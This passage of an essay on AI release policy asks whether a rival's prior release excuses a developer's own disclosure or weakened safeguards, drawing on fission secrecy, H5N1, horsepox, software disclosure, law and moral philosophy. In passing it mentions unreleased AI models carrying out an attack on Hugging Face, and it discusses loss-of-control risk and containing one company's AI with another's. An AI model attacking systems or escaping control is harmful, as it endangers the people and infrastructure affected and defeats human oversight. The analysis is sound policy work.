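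Pegram, who did not know how many people Szilard's group had won over, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A physicist in Britain decided to warn his government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes.

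So Szilard was right that the first French paper had left something important to protect. But Columbia couldn't have protected it alone, because the French had made the same measurement and were determined to publish it.

### How they restored restraint in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but most of their American colleagues continued. Szilard asked a government committee for help, but an admiral only suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

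He had already begun to do so. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor's chain reaction can keep going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. But Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

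German scientists later measured the same property, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the episode is good evidence that a detail can be worth withholding long after the general idea became public.

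Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to delay a paper. He had predicted that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium, but didn't realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb. On 15 June, before physicists had organised a general system for delaying papers, two researchers at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, without having seen its connection with fission.

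Physicists as far away as Britain protested this publication, and their protests helped those who wanted more secrecy. By Fermi's reasoning of 1939, it should have freed others to publish the rest. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just proposed that journal editors send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would pass sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and publish them later, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he and his colleagues controlled what American physicists published on fission. Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and notes that it was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

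Protecting credit for discoveries can't fully explain why Breit succeeded, because Szilard's 1939 plan had also tried to do that. The war had made the danger much harder to dismiss. By June 1940 the German army was pursuing the remaining French forces, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed a plan like his six months earlier. Breit also belonged to the National Academy of Sciences and ran his plan through one of its committees, so editors had reason to expect that others would comply. And most of the physicists involved were now on the same side. Companies that compete for the same customers would have less reason to trust each other.

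### Bird flu and the details that were still private

By January 2012, doctors had confirmed 577 human infections with the bird flu virus H5N1, 340 of them fatal, but no one had reported sustained spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how influenza might spread in people. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and both teams had submitted papers to leading journals.

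The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board could only advise, so the journals remained free to publish.

Journalists had already reported Fouchier's main result from a conference in Malta, so nobody could still hide the fact that such a virus was possible. The conference had not disclosed the mutations or methods, and the board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions but share those details only with people who needed them.

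Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012) objected in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* that they had used only published methods and that other virologists could do similar experiments without their paper. They also wanted many people to have the details, including health services in affected countries, vaccine makers, and laboratories that might otherwise create a dangerous variant by accident.

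These two arguments conflict, because results that other virologists could easily have worked out would have been of little use to health services. If health services badly needed to know which mutations to look for, the paper must have contained information they couldn't already get from the published methods, and that information could also have helped someone trying to make the virus.

What Fouchier had disclosed in Malta was also unclear. According to *Science versus Spin* (2012), a critical account of his public statements, reporters at the conference quoted him as saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. One wrote that it killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Fouchier disputed both claims the following February, when he was trying to calm public fears. So anyone who argued before then that his results were already public might have had the wrong results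 in mind.

In March 2012 the NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did directly enable misuse and that health officials wouldn't benefit much soon. The NSABB didn't list the fact that Fouchier had already presented his work among its reasons.

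There was also a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency willing to take on the task. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported a complaint from another member, Michael Osterholm, that the board had to choose between full publication and none. Breit's committee could manage with a short list of trusted physicists, but Fouchier's team wanted to include public health services from Egypt to Indonesia, and each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely.

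### Horsepox and the argument that nothing was new

In January 2018, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published a paper on how they had made horsepox, a virus that may be extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. They hoped to use it as a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate that virus. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

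*Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) replied that talented scientists could already extract the knowledge from published work. The paper's academic editor agreed. *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018) argued that other researchers had already reported each step, and quoted the publisher's review committee, which had found no new information "specifically enabling" the creation of smallpox. Papers about attacks on AI models also often defend publication by citing earlier papers on similar techniques.

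Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, answered that nobody had published a synthesis of any virus in this group before. Even if the paper was a minor technical advance, he thought it unwise to put the full instructions in one place. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization on smallpox research, as saying that the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) partly supports Inglesby, noting that people had considered such a synthesis infeasible until Evans's team did it.

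The two sides were partly assessing different things. Thiel checked whether the steps were new and found that none was. Inglesby considered how much work remained for someone who had to find the steps, combine them and solve the problems that arose. The paper might have been of little use to an expert who already knew the literature but much more useful to someone less experienced.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, added that hardly anyone outside synthetic biology would have connected horsepox with smallpox, but news articles then explained the link. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Esvelt thinks that even citing a public source adds to the danger, because each citation makes the information slightly easier to find. He therefore left the citations out of one paragraph of his article.

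Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, offer a way to decide between these positions. They measure a finding's danger against what is already widely available but, like Commey, also consider who might misuse it. Sharing a finding that is easy to rediscover adds little danger if the likely misusers are a few highly capable groups, but it can be risky if there are many less capable ones. Lewis and colleagues also compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find matters most.

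By this test, Noyce and Evans had a reasonable case in 2018. They stressed that the work required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a separate review, also concluded that the paper would mainly benefit highly experienced people, who would still need extra time and money to recreate smallpox. But Noyce and Evans also reported that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. Nobody can withdraw the paper, and more people may be able to use it as the work gets cheaper, so a claim that publication adds little may stop being true.

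The claimed benefit was also doubtful. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found weak scientific evidence for a horsepox vaccine and an even weaker business case. According to Inglesby, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its sample of horsepox, so the team didn't need to make the virus. Similar work that others had published could at most show that the paper did little harm, and gave no reason to publish it.

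Inglesby also doubted that journals could prevent such publications, since a paper that several journals reject needs only one to accept it. He wanted reviewers to consider the danger before scientists began an experiment. By the time a team has results, other people know about them and the researchers' careers give them a reason to publish. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can also backfire, because a public dispute reveals to potential misusers which findings experts consider most dangerous.

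### Why software researchers set deadlines

People who find software flaws face this choice so often that they have developed rules for it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the vendor (the company or group that maintains the software) and sets a deadline for a patch, then publishes the details once the patch is out or the deadline has passed.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model how long a vendor should have to patch a flaw before the finder publishes it. The vendor chooses when to release the patch, and releasing it sooner costs more. A few attackers find the flaw independently and do some damage while it is secret, but attackers do much more if it is published before there is a patch. The vendor bears only part of this damage, so without a deadline it typically takes longer than is best for society. A deadline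 gives it a reason to patch sooner, because it would bear part of the extra damage from publication. If the deadline is too short, the details are published before users have a patch.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch costs the vendor 144 units divided by the number of weeks it takes, so a faster patch costs more. Until the patch is out, users lose 1 unit a week while the flaw is secret and 10 a week once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses and releases the patch on the date that minimizes its own total cost.

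| When the finder publishes | When the vendor patches | Cost of the patch | Damage to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | After 24 weeks | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| After 12 weeks | After 12 weeks | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| After 4 weeks | After 7.6 weeks | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Immediately | After 7.6 weeks | 19 | 76 | 95 |

Twelve weeks is the best deadline here. The vendor meets it exactly, because missing it would be worse for the vendor than hurrying. With a four-week deadline, the vendor prefers to miss it, which harms users.

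Now suppose someone else has already published the flaw, so users lose 10 units a week whatever the finder does. Keeping quiet no longer protects anyone, and publishing may help because some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off part of the program. Arora, Telang and Xu find that the best deadline is shorter when some users have such workarounds, although users without them can end up worse off.

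But a flaw under attack isn't always widely known. A single spy agency may be using it against a few targets, and publishing the details would let criminals use it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows for this in *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*. It gives vendors 90 days to patch an ordinary flaw and, if they do, waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days, but that still gives it a chance to protect users before other attackers learn the details.

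In July 2025 Project Zero also started a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline expires. It gives no technical details at that stage. The trial separates the fact that a danger exists from the information needed to exploit it, as the NSABB first tried to do for H5N1.

The distinction is harder to maintain once a patch is out, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox's fixes. If AI models make this routine, waiting 30 days to publish the details will protect users less, and vendors will have to deliver patches faster.

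### What defenders can do with the details

Prior disclosure is a much better reason to publish a software flaw than to publish a measurement that would help build a bomb. When attackers already know about a flaw, the vendor can still fix it and users can install the patch, often within weeks. In 1940, knowing that carbon absorbs few neutrons would not have helped anyone protect a city. The figure would have helped physicists build reactors, but those could wait, and a hostile government could have used it too. All of this was true even though fission was already public knowledge.

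H5N1 falls between these cases. Knowing the dangerous mutations is useful because laboratories can look for them in samples from birds. But the minority on the NSABB pointed out that existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. A slow defence gives attackers more time to use the details before anyone is safer.

Defenders also may not need all the details. After the horsepox paper, the US government and companies that make synthetic DNA began considering how to strengthen checks on customers' orders. They needed to know that such a synthesis was possible, but not necessarily how to do it. Esvelt suggested that the researchers could have made the same technical point with a virus of similar size that had no especially deadly relative.

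Withholding details can harm defenders too. In 2013 researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no treatment, but this also limited how many other researchers could look for one. Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium that makes the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues use the case to warn against too much caution. But the laboratories found the mistake by testing samples sent to them directly, so a limited group of defenders could correct it without the researchers first publishing the sequence.

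## Do law and ethics accept a prior release as an excuse?

The scientists in these disputes mostly decided for themselves what to publish, but in March 1979 an American judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine had argued that printing the information would reveal no secrets because any diligent reader could already find it elsewhere.

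### The hydrogen bomb article

The case was *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose nuclear weapon design data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Judge Warren found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and not public. He added that even collecting public facts takes skill, because the author has to recognise which facts matter and ask the right questions. Inglesby later made much the same point about the horsepox paper.

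Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that don't work. The magazine's side also argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren replied that time itself can matter a great deal, and that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one. AI developers make the same argument for delaying a release by six months.

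He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but later judges could correct that. If he wrongly allowed it, he might contribute to a nuclear war. He issued a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew. His comparison is a good reason for caution about anything irreversible, including the release of a model's weights. On its own, though, it could justify suppressing almost anything, since someone can usually describe a catastrophe that publication might cause.

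In June the magazine presented better evidence. The government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and for several years anyone could read them in a library at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. Newspapers and magazines had also written about the concepts, some during the case.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the injunction. Judge Warren found the press articles vague and speculative, but found Morland's accurate and detailed on all three concepts. He couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read the reports in the library, and he held that a mistaken release didn't bind the government.

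The first answer is stronger. A vague article isn't a substitute for a precise one, just as a model that can find software flaws may not be a substitute for one that can exploit them. The second answer makes publicity depend on what the government intended, but a foreign weapons designer who had copied the report would have had the secret either way.

According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the secret information. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. The government didn't have to concede that the magazine had been right in March, and no higher court settled the question. The case shows that an injunction against one publisher can become useless once others have published the same information, but it doesn't establish that the law permits a second publication whenever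 there has been a first.

### Why leaked secrets stay classified

For people who work with official secrets, the American rule is stricter. Warren relied on *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), a case about a book by former officials. The appeals court held that classified information becomes public only when the government officially discloses it. It reasoned that readers know rumours are unreliable but will believe an official who is in a position to know. Under President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009), a leak doesn't automatically declassify the same or similar information. An official who repeats a leaked secret therefore can't use its earlier publication as a defence.

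That reasoning also applies to some AI findings. If people suspect that a dangerous technique works, a leading developer tells them something new by confirming it, even without giving details. But it doesn't apply to model weights, because a downloaded model works whether or not anyone official vouches for it.

The rule also binds people who have agreed to keep secrets, and most AI developers have not agreed to keep secret what their rivals publish. A developer that has promised a government or its customers that it will withhold something is in a similar position to the official. A rival's release may make the promise less useful, but the developer still needs the other party's permission to break it.

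### Export controls that loosen as open models improve

American export controls generally don't cover published software or technology, so a developer can take its own model outside the controls by putting the weights online. This doesn't normally free a rival to export its own unpublished weights, however similar the two models are.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that would have helped such rivals too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But it exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

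To apply the exemption, an exporter would find the most capable published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and then work out how many operations it takes to train a model that capable. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Exporters could make this judgement themselves, using official guidance, or ask the Bureau.

If a company had published a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, every closed model trained with between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations would have become free to export, whoever had made it. The National Law Review described this as letting the scale "float upwards". No official would have had to decide that the exempted models were safe.

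The Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, so the exemption probably freed no models at first. But prior releases had also influenced the choice of 10^26 as the threshold. The Bureau said that controls on models below it would be ineffective because companies already stored such models around the world and foreign suppliers offered them.

Officials made the exemption because they thought nobody who wanted to threaten American security would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. This reasoning is convincing for a thief who wants general ability, but less convincing for one who wants a particular dangerous skill, since a closed model could score lower on average than the best open one and still be better at biology. Officials could have addressed this by comparing models separately in each dangerous field.

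The rule also placed no new restrictions on hosted access, so a developer couldn't use the exemption to argue that it may drop its filters or stop vetting users.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would formalise the decision in a regulation and later issue a replacement.

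The legal position remained unsettled. In November 2025 a senator asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. The law firm Pillsbury, writing after that request, still described the rescission as "planned" and said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. The exemption is therefore useful evidence of how a government might reason about prior releases, but developers can't rely on it.

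The general exclusion for published information is older than the Diffusion Rule and doesn't depend on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, earlier controls on exports of advanced chips to China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries also remained in place. The government can still use export law against individual models. It did so with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

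### What the EU's code permits

The European Union has a similar exemption. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In Commitment 6, signatories promise to protect their most powerful models against theft and leaks. A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

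The code's exemption is narrow. A closed model that is only as good as the best open one still needs protection. So does one that is worse than a rival's closed model, however badly the rival guards it. Google DeepMind's own exception for "publicly available" models could also cover hosted ones, so the company might rely on it and still fall short of the code.

Commitment 5, which covers safeguards such as filters and refusal training, has no equivalent exemption. Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair of the drafting groups, find it unclear whether a developer may weaken these safeguards because of a competitor. The wording gives some reason to think this is not allowed, since signatories must show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and the code states that some risks, such as accidents, grow with the number of users.

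But developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code encourages them to study what other models on the market can do. A developer could try to include a comparison with its rivals in those criteria, but it would have to justify the criteria to the EU's AI Office, which might well object.

The code does let developers compare models for safety in one way. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and so avoid some duties, such as giving outside evaluators the access it would otherwise owe them. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The signatory must also know the reference model well, in some cases including its weights.

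The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, though a model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without one if there is no good reason to think it unsafe. This requirement is closer to the European transport rule than to a competitor clause.

### When several defendants each did enough

Even if regulators allow a release, someone harmed by it may sue. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. A developer might hope to win on that test by showing that the attacker could have done the same damage with a rival's model.

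Williams and colleagues explain why this excuse could fail, using the example of a worker who breathes asbestos at five companies' mines. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer, so each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without it. If courts accepted this, all five companies would escape liability for an illness they caused together. In some jurisdictions, courts would therefore hold each company liable.

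The principle predates the law on asbestos. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by a railway's locomotive merged with another fire and destroyed a man's property. Wisconsin's highest court held the railway liable, although the other fire alone would have caused the same damage.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the principle might apply when several models contribute to one person's injury, for instance when people use them to make sexual images of her without her consent. They present this as a risk for companies, not as settled law.

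A hacker who used only one model is a different case. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but a rival's model that the hacker never opened contributed nothing to the crime. The developer of the model he used would be arguing that he could have used the rival's instead, and a court may give that little weight. To win, the victim would probably still have to show that the developer was careless and that it should share responsibility for a crime somebody else chose to commit.

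### If I don't do it, someone else will

Philosophers have examined the same excuse as a moral question. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but he correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that a hired assassin could defend himself in the same way, so anyone who accepts the argument has to explain which acts it doesn't excuse.

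Derek Parfit offered part of an explanation in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He first argued that it matters whether your act makes a difference. In one example, four rescuers are needed to save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, someone else will take your place. Someone who divides the credit equally would join the four, because a share of 25 lives is more than ten. The ten other people would then die, even though they could have been saved as well as the miners.

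This supports measuring marginal risk. A developer should consider what would change if it acted differently, and sometimes very little would. It is a mistake for each of ten developers to base its decision on a tenth of the blame for all the harm that AI does.

Parfit thought it was also a mistake to consider only what one's own act changes. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter's act changes the outcome, but together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The asbestos ruling follows similar reasoning.

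Parfit didn't blame everyone whose act was unnecessary, however. He held that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose developer A releases a model that gives criminals everything they need, and developer B then releases an equally good one that adds nothing. If B would have released its model whatever A did, A alone couldn't have prevented the harm, so A and B caused it together. If B released its model only because A had already done so, A alone could have prevented the harm, so B isn't part of the group.

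Under Parfit's test, a developer has a good excuse if it was really holding back and a rival made its restraint pointless. A developer that would have released its model anyway doesn't have this excuse, even though its release did no more damage. Companies tend to explain a release by saying they had planned it all along, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. That may be a good answer to the charge that they gave in to competition, but it would weaken their claim that only the first developer was responsible.

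### Small additions to a large harm

The excuse depends on the later release adding nothing. The earlier evidence on misuse suggests that a later release more often adds a little, perhaps by reaching amateurs who couldn't use the first model.

Glover also imagined a hundred armed bandits attacking a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, and everyone goes hungry. The bandits later feel guilty, so the next time each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have done no noticeable harm to anyone, but the villagers still have nothing to eat. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

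Parfit similarly argued that small chances and small effects count for more when many people are at risk. Suppose a release raises each hospital's chance of suffering a serious cyberattack in a given year by 0.02 percentage points. No hospital could detect the change. But across 10,000 hospitals, the release would cause two extra attacks a year on average, and five such releases would cause ten. The same reasoning applies to a single huge disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people amounts to an average of ten deaths.

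A developer that calls its marginal risk "small" therefore needs to multiply it by the number of people exposed before deciding that it is acceptable. The total may still be acceptable, because the release could help hospitals fix more flaws than attackers find. But the developer has to show that the benefit is larger than the harm, not just that each hospital's risk has hardly changed.

### Reasons not to take part

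Bernard Williams, a philosopher who criticised judging acts only by their consequences, doubted that even an accurate calculation of those consequences would settle the matter. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. By taking the job, George would help his family and slow the research down.

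A utilitarian, who wants the best overall result, would tell George to accept the job. Bernard Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more preference to weigh, and makes him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams didn't think personal convictions always outweigh the overall result. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by personally shooting the other one, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

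An engineer whose employer asks him to remove a model's safeguards because a rival has none is in a position much like George's. He may have good reason to refuse even if a colleague will do the work instead. It is less clear that a company has convictions of this kind, but it can make promises and be complicit in what people do with its products. Someone who makes a sexual image of a real person without her consent wrongs her, even if another image generator would have produced an equally convincing picture. A company that knowingly builds a tool for this purpose takes part in that wrong. A company that releases a general-purpose model is further removed from the abuse, so this objection is weaker and the likely consequences matter more.

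Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reasonably reply that if a refusal protects nobody, it may harm other people just to keep the developer's conscience clean. George's children would go without his salary. A hospital might go without a tool that could find flaws in its software, while criminals attack it using a rival's model. The case for refusing is weakest when the harm would be the same either way and the people who lose out never agreed to the sacrifice.

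But George's colleague knew who would take the job and what he would do with it. A developer rarely knows as much about a rival's model or the people who might misuse it. The developer may also hope to do some good, as George would, by drawing users away from a more reckless rival. A model with good safeguards could reduce accidents this way, since ordinary users may be happy to switch. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because people who want a model without safeguards have the least reason to leave a rival that offers one.

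## What happens when every developer reasons this way?

Ten developers could each decide that a release is acceptable because the other nine have already created most of the risk. Even if each is right about how little risk its own release adds, together they may create a risk that none would have accepted at the start. For many kinds of harm, each release also adds much more risk than this reasoning suggests.

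### How accident risks add up

Some accidents are so bad that they can happen only once, such as people permanently losing control of a powerful AI system. Suppose that each developer has the same chance, p, of causing one, and that these chances are independent. The second developer makes a difference only if the first has avoided the accident, the third only if the first two have, and so on. The nth developer therefore adds this much to the total risk:

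p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If p is 1%, the first developer adds 1 percentage point of risk and the second adds 0.99. Williams and colleagues give the same example and say that two such models could carry twice the risk of one.

| Each developer's chance | Added by the second developer | Added by the tenth | Total risk from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 points | 0.91 points | 9.6% |
| 10% | 9 points | 3.9 points | 65% |
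| 50% | 25 points | 0.1 points | 99.9% |

Later developers add little risk only when the earlier ones have already made disaster very likely. The risk also builds up over time. If ten developers each run a 1% risk every year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 63%.

The commenter's example in the LessWrong debate seemed to show the opposite, because a third developer added less than three percentage points to the risk. In the example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that such an AI is unsafe. With one developer, the risk is 80% times 90%, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, so the risk is 86.4%. With three, that chance is 99.2%, and the risk is 89.28%.

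The third developer adds so little because it matters only if the other two both fail, and the chance of that is 4%. If each developer had a 1% chance of success instead of 80%, the three would add 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 points. The commenter also assumed that if a safe AI came first, it would stop anyone from building an unsafe one later. Without that assumption, the third developer would add 5.6 points instead of 2.88 in the original example.

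The post's author replied that adding the risks together becomes more accurate as the risks get smaller. The commenter conceded that the example left out coordination. Three developers may find it harder than two to agree not to build such an AI, so the third could do more damage by preventing an agreement than by building one.

Other accidents can happen repeatedly, so the risk from them doesn't level off. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and what people have called "AI psychosis". In an invented example, developer A has 100 million users, and its model gives dangerous health advice to one in a million of them each month. Developer B has 50 million users and better safeguards, with a rate of one in 10 million. A's model harms 100 people a month and B's harms 5. If B lowers its safeguards to A's level, its model will harm 50, and the total will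 rise from 105 to 150. B can't argue that the extra 45 people would have gone to A for bad advice, because they weren't seeking it.

Developers may also fail together, since they use similar training methods and tests. If half of each developer's 1% risk came from a flaw they all shared, a second developer would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the chance that at least one model failed. But the chance that both failed would be about 0.5%, fifty times what it would be if their failures were independent. Using one company's AI to contain another's would therefore be less reliable.

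A developer can cause some of these accidents without releasing anything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies' staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because unreleased models carried it out. Withholding a model therefore does less to prevent accidents than to prevent misuse.

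### How one careless developer lowers everyone's safeguards

Williams and colleagues describe how one company could start a "race to the bottom" by dropping its safeguards. If its rivals lowered theirs to avoid losing business, protection could fall across the industry almost at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this.

But a promise to stay "more protective" than a careless rival requires very little, and the damage grows when several developers rely on it. Suppose five developers each face 200 attempts at misuse. Four stop 90% of the attempts and the fifth stops 10%, so 260 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Each of the four could keep the promise by stopping only 11%, but if they all did so, 892 attempts would succeed.

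This overstates the change, because some of the people the careful developers had stopped would have tried the fifth developer's model. If half of them did, about 584 people would have succeeded before the change and 932 after it, still an increase of 60%. A promise to be at least as protective as the median developer would have kept the four at 90%.

Risk can also rise gradually without anyone abandoning their safeguards, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. The LessWrong post adds that a developer can always make a step look smaller by dividing it. If a rule allows each release to add no more than 1 point of risk, a company whose next model would add 6 points can release six intermediate versions instead. Five developers that each used the full allowance four times a year would add up to 20 points a year.

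Measuring against a fixed baseline would show the accumulated increase, but each company controls only its own share, so someone would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies. Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total. They add that the public may react more slowly to a gradual increase than to a sudden one.

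### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also make honest mistakes about whether a release is safe. Suppose that a release would be dangerous, and that each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member's judgment determines what happens, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

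This makes a first release weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a release is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that each developer's judgement is right 90% of the time. A developer that has judged release dangerous should put the chance that it is safe at 10%. The developer then learns that at least one of its four rivals has released. This would almost certainly happen if release were safe, but it would also happen 34% of the time if release were dangerous. The developer should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that release is safe only to 24%.

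If the other three rivals had finished comparable models and decided against releasing them, the estimate would fall to about 0.1%. But if they had said nothing because they hadn't finished, the developer could infer very little from their silence. Commercial pressure weakens the evidence further, since a company that needs the revenue may release a model despite its own doubts. Evidence gathered after a release is usually more informative. OpenAI, for example, looked for misuse of the smaller GPT-2 models before it published the full one.

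Competitor clauses can make the curse worse. When one developer mistakenly releases a dangerous model, these clauses can give every other developer a reason to lower its safeguards, including those that had judged the danger correctly.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should lean towards what the group thinks, for example by sharing their reasons or deferring to the majority. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because one developer could wrongly block a safe release. If a release were safe and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one of five would block it 41% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either direction. All these figures assume that developers make mistakes independently, and five developers that relied on the same flawed test would gain much less from voting.

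Connor Leahy followed something like this principle in 2019, when he withheld his copy of GPT-2 although he still believed most of his arguments for publishing it. But he had nothing to sell, and a company in his position might have lost a great deal by withholding the model.

### Why close races are dangerous

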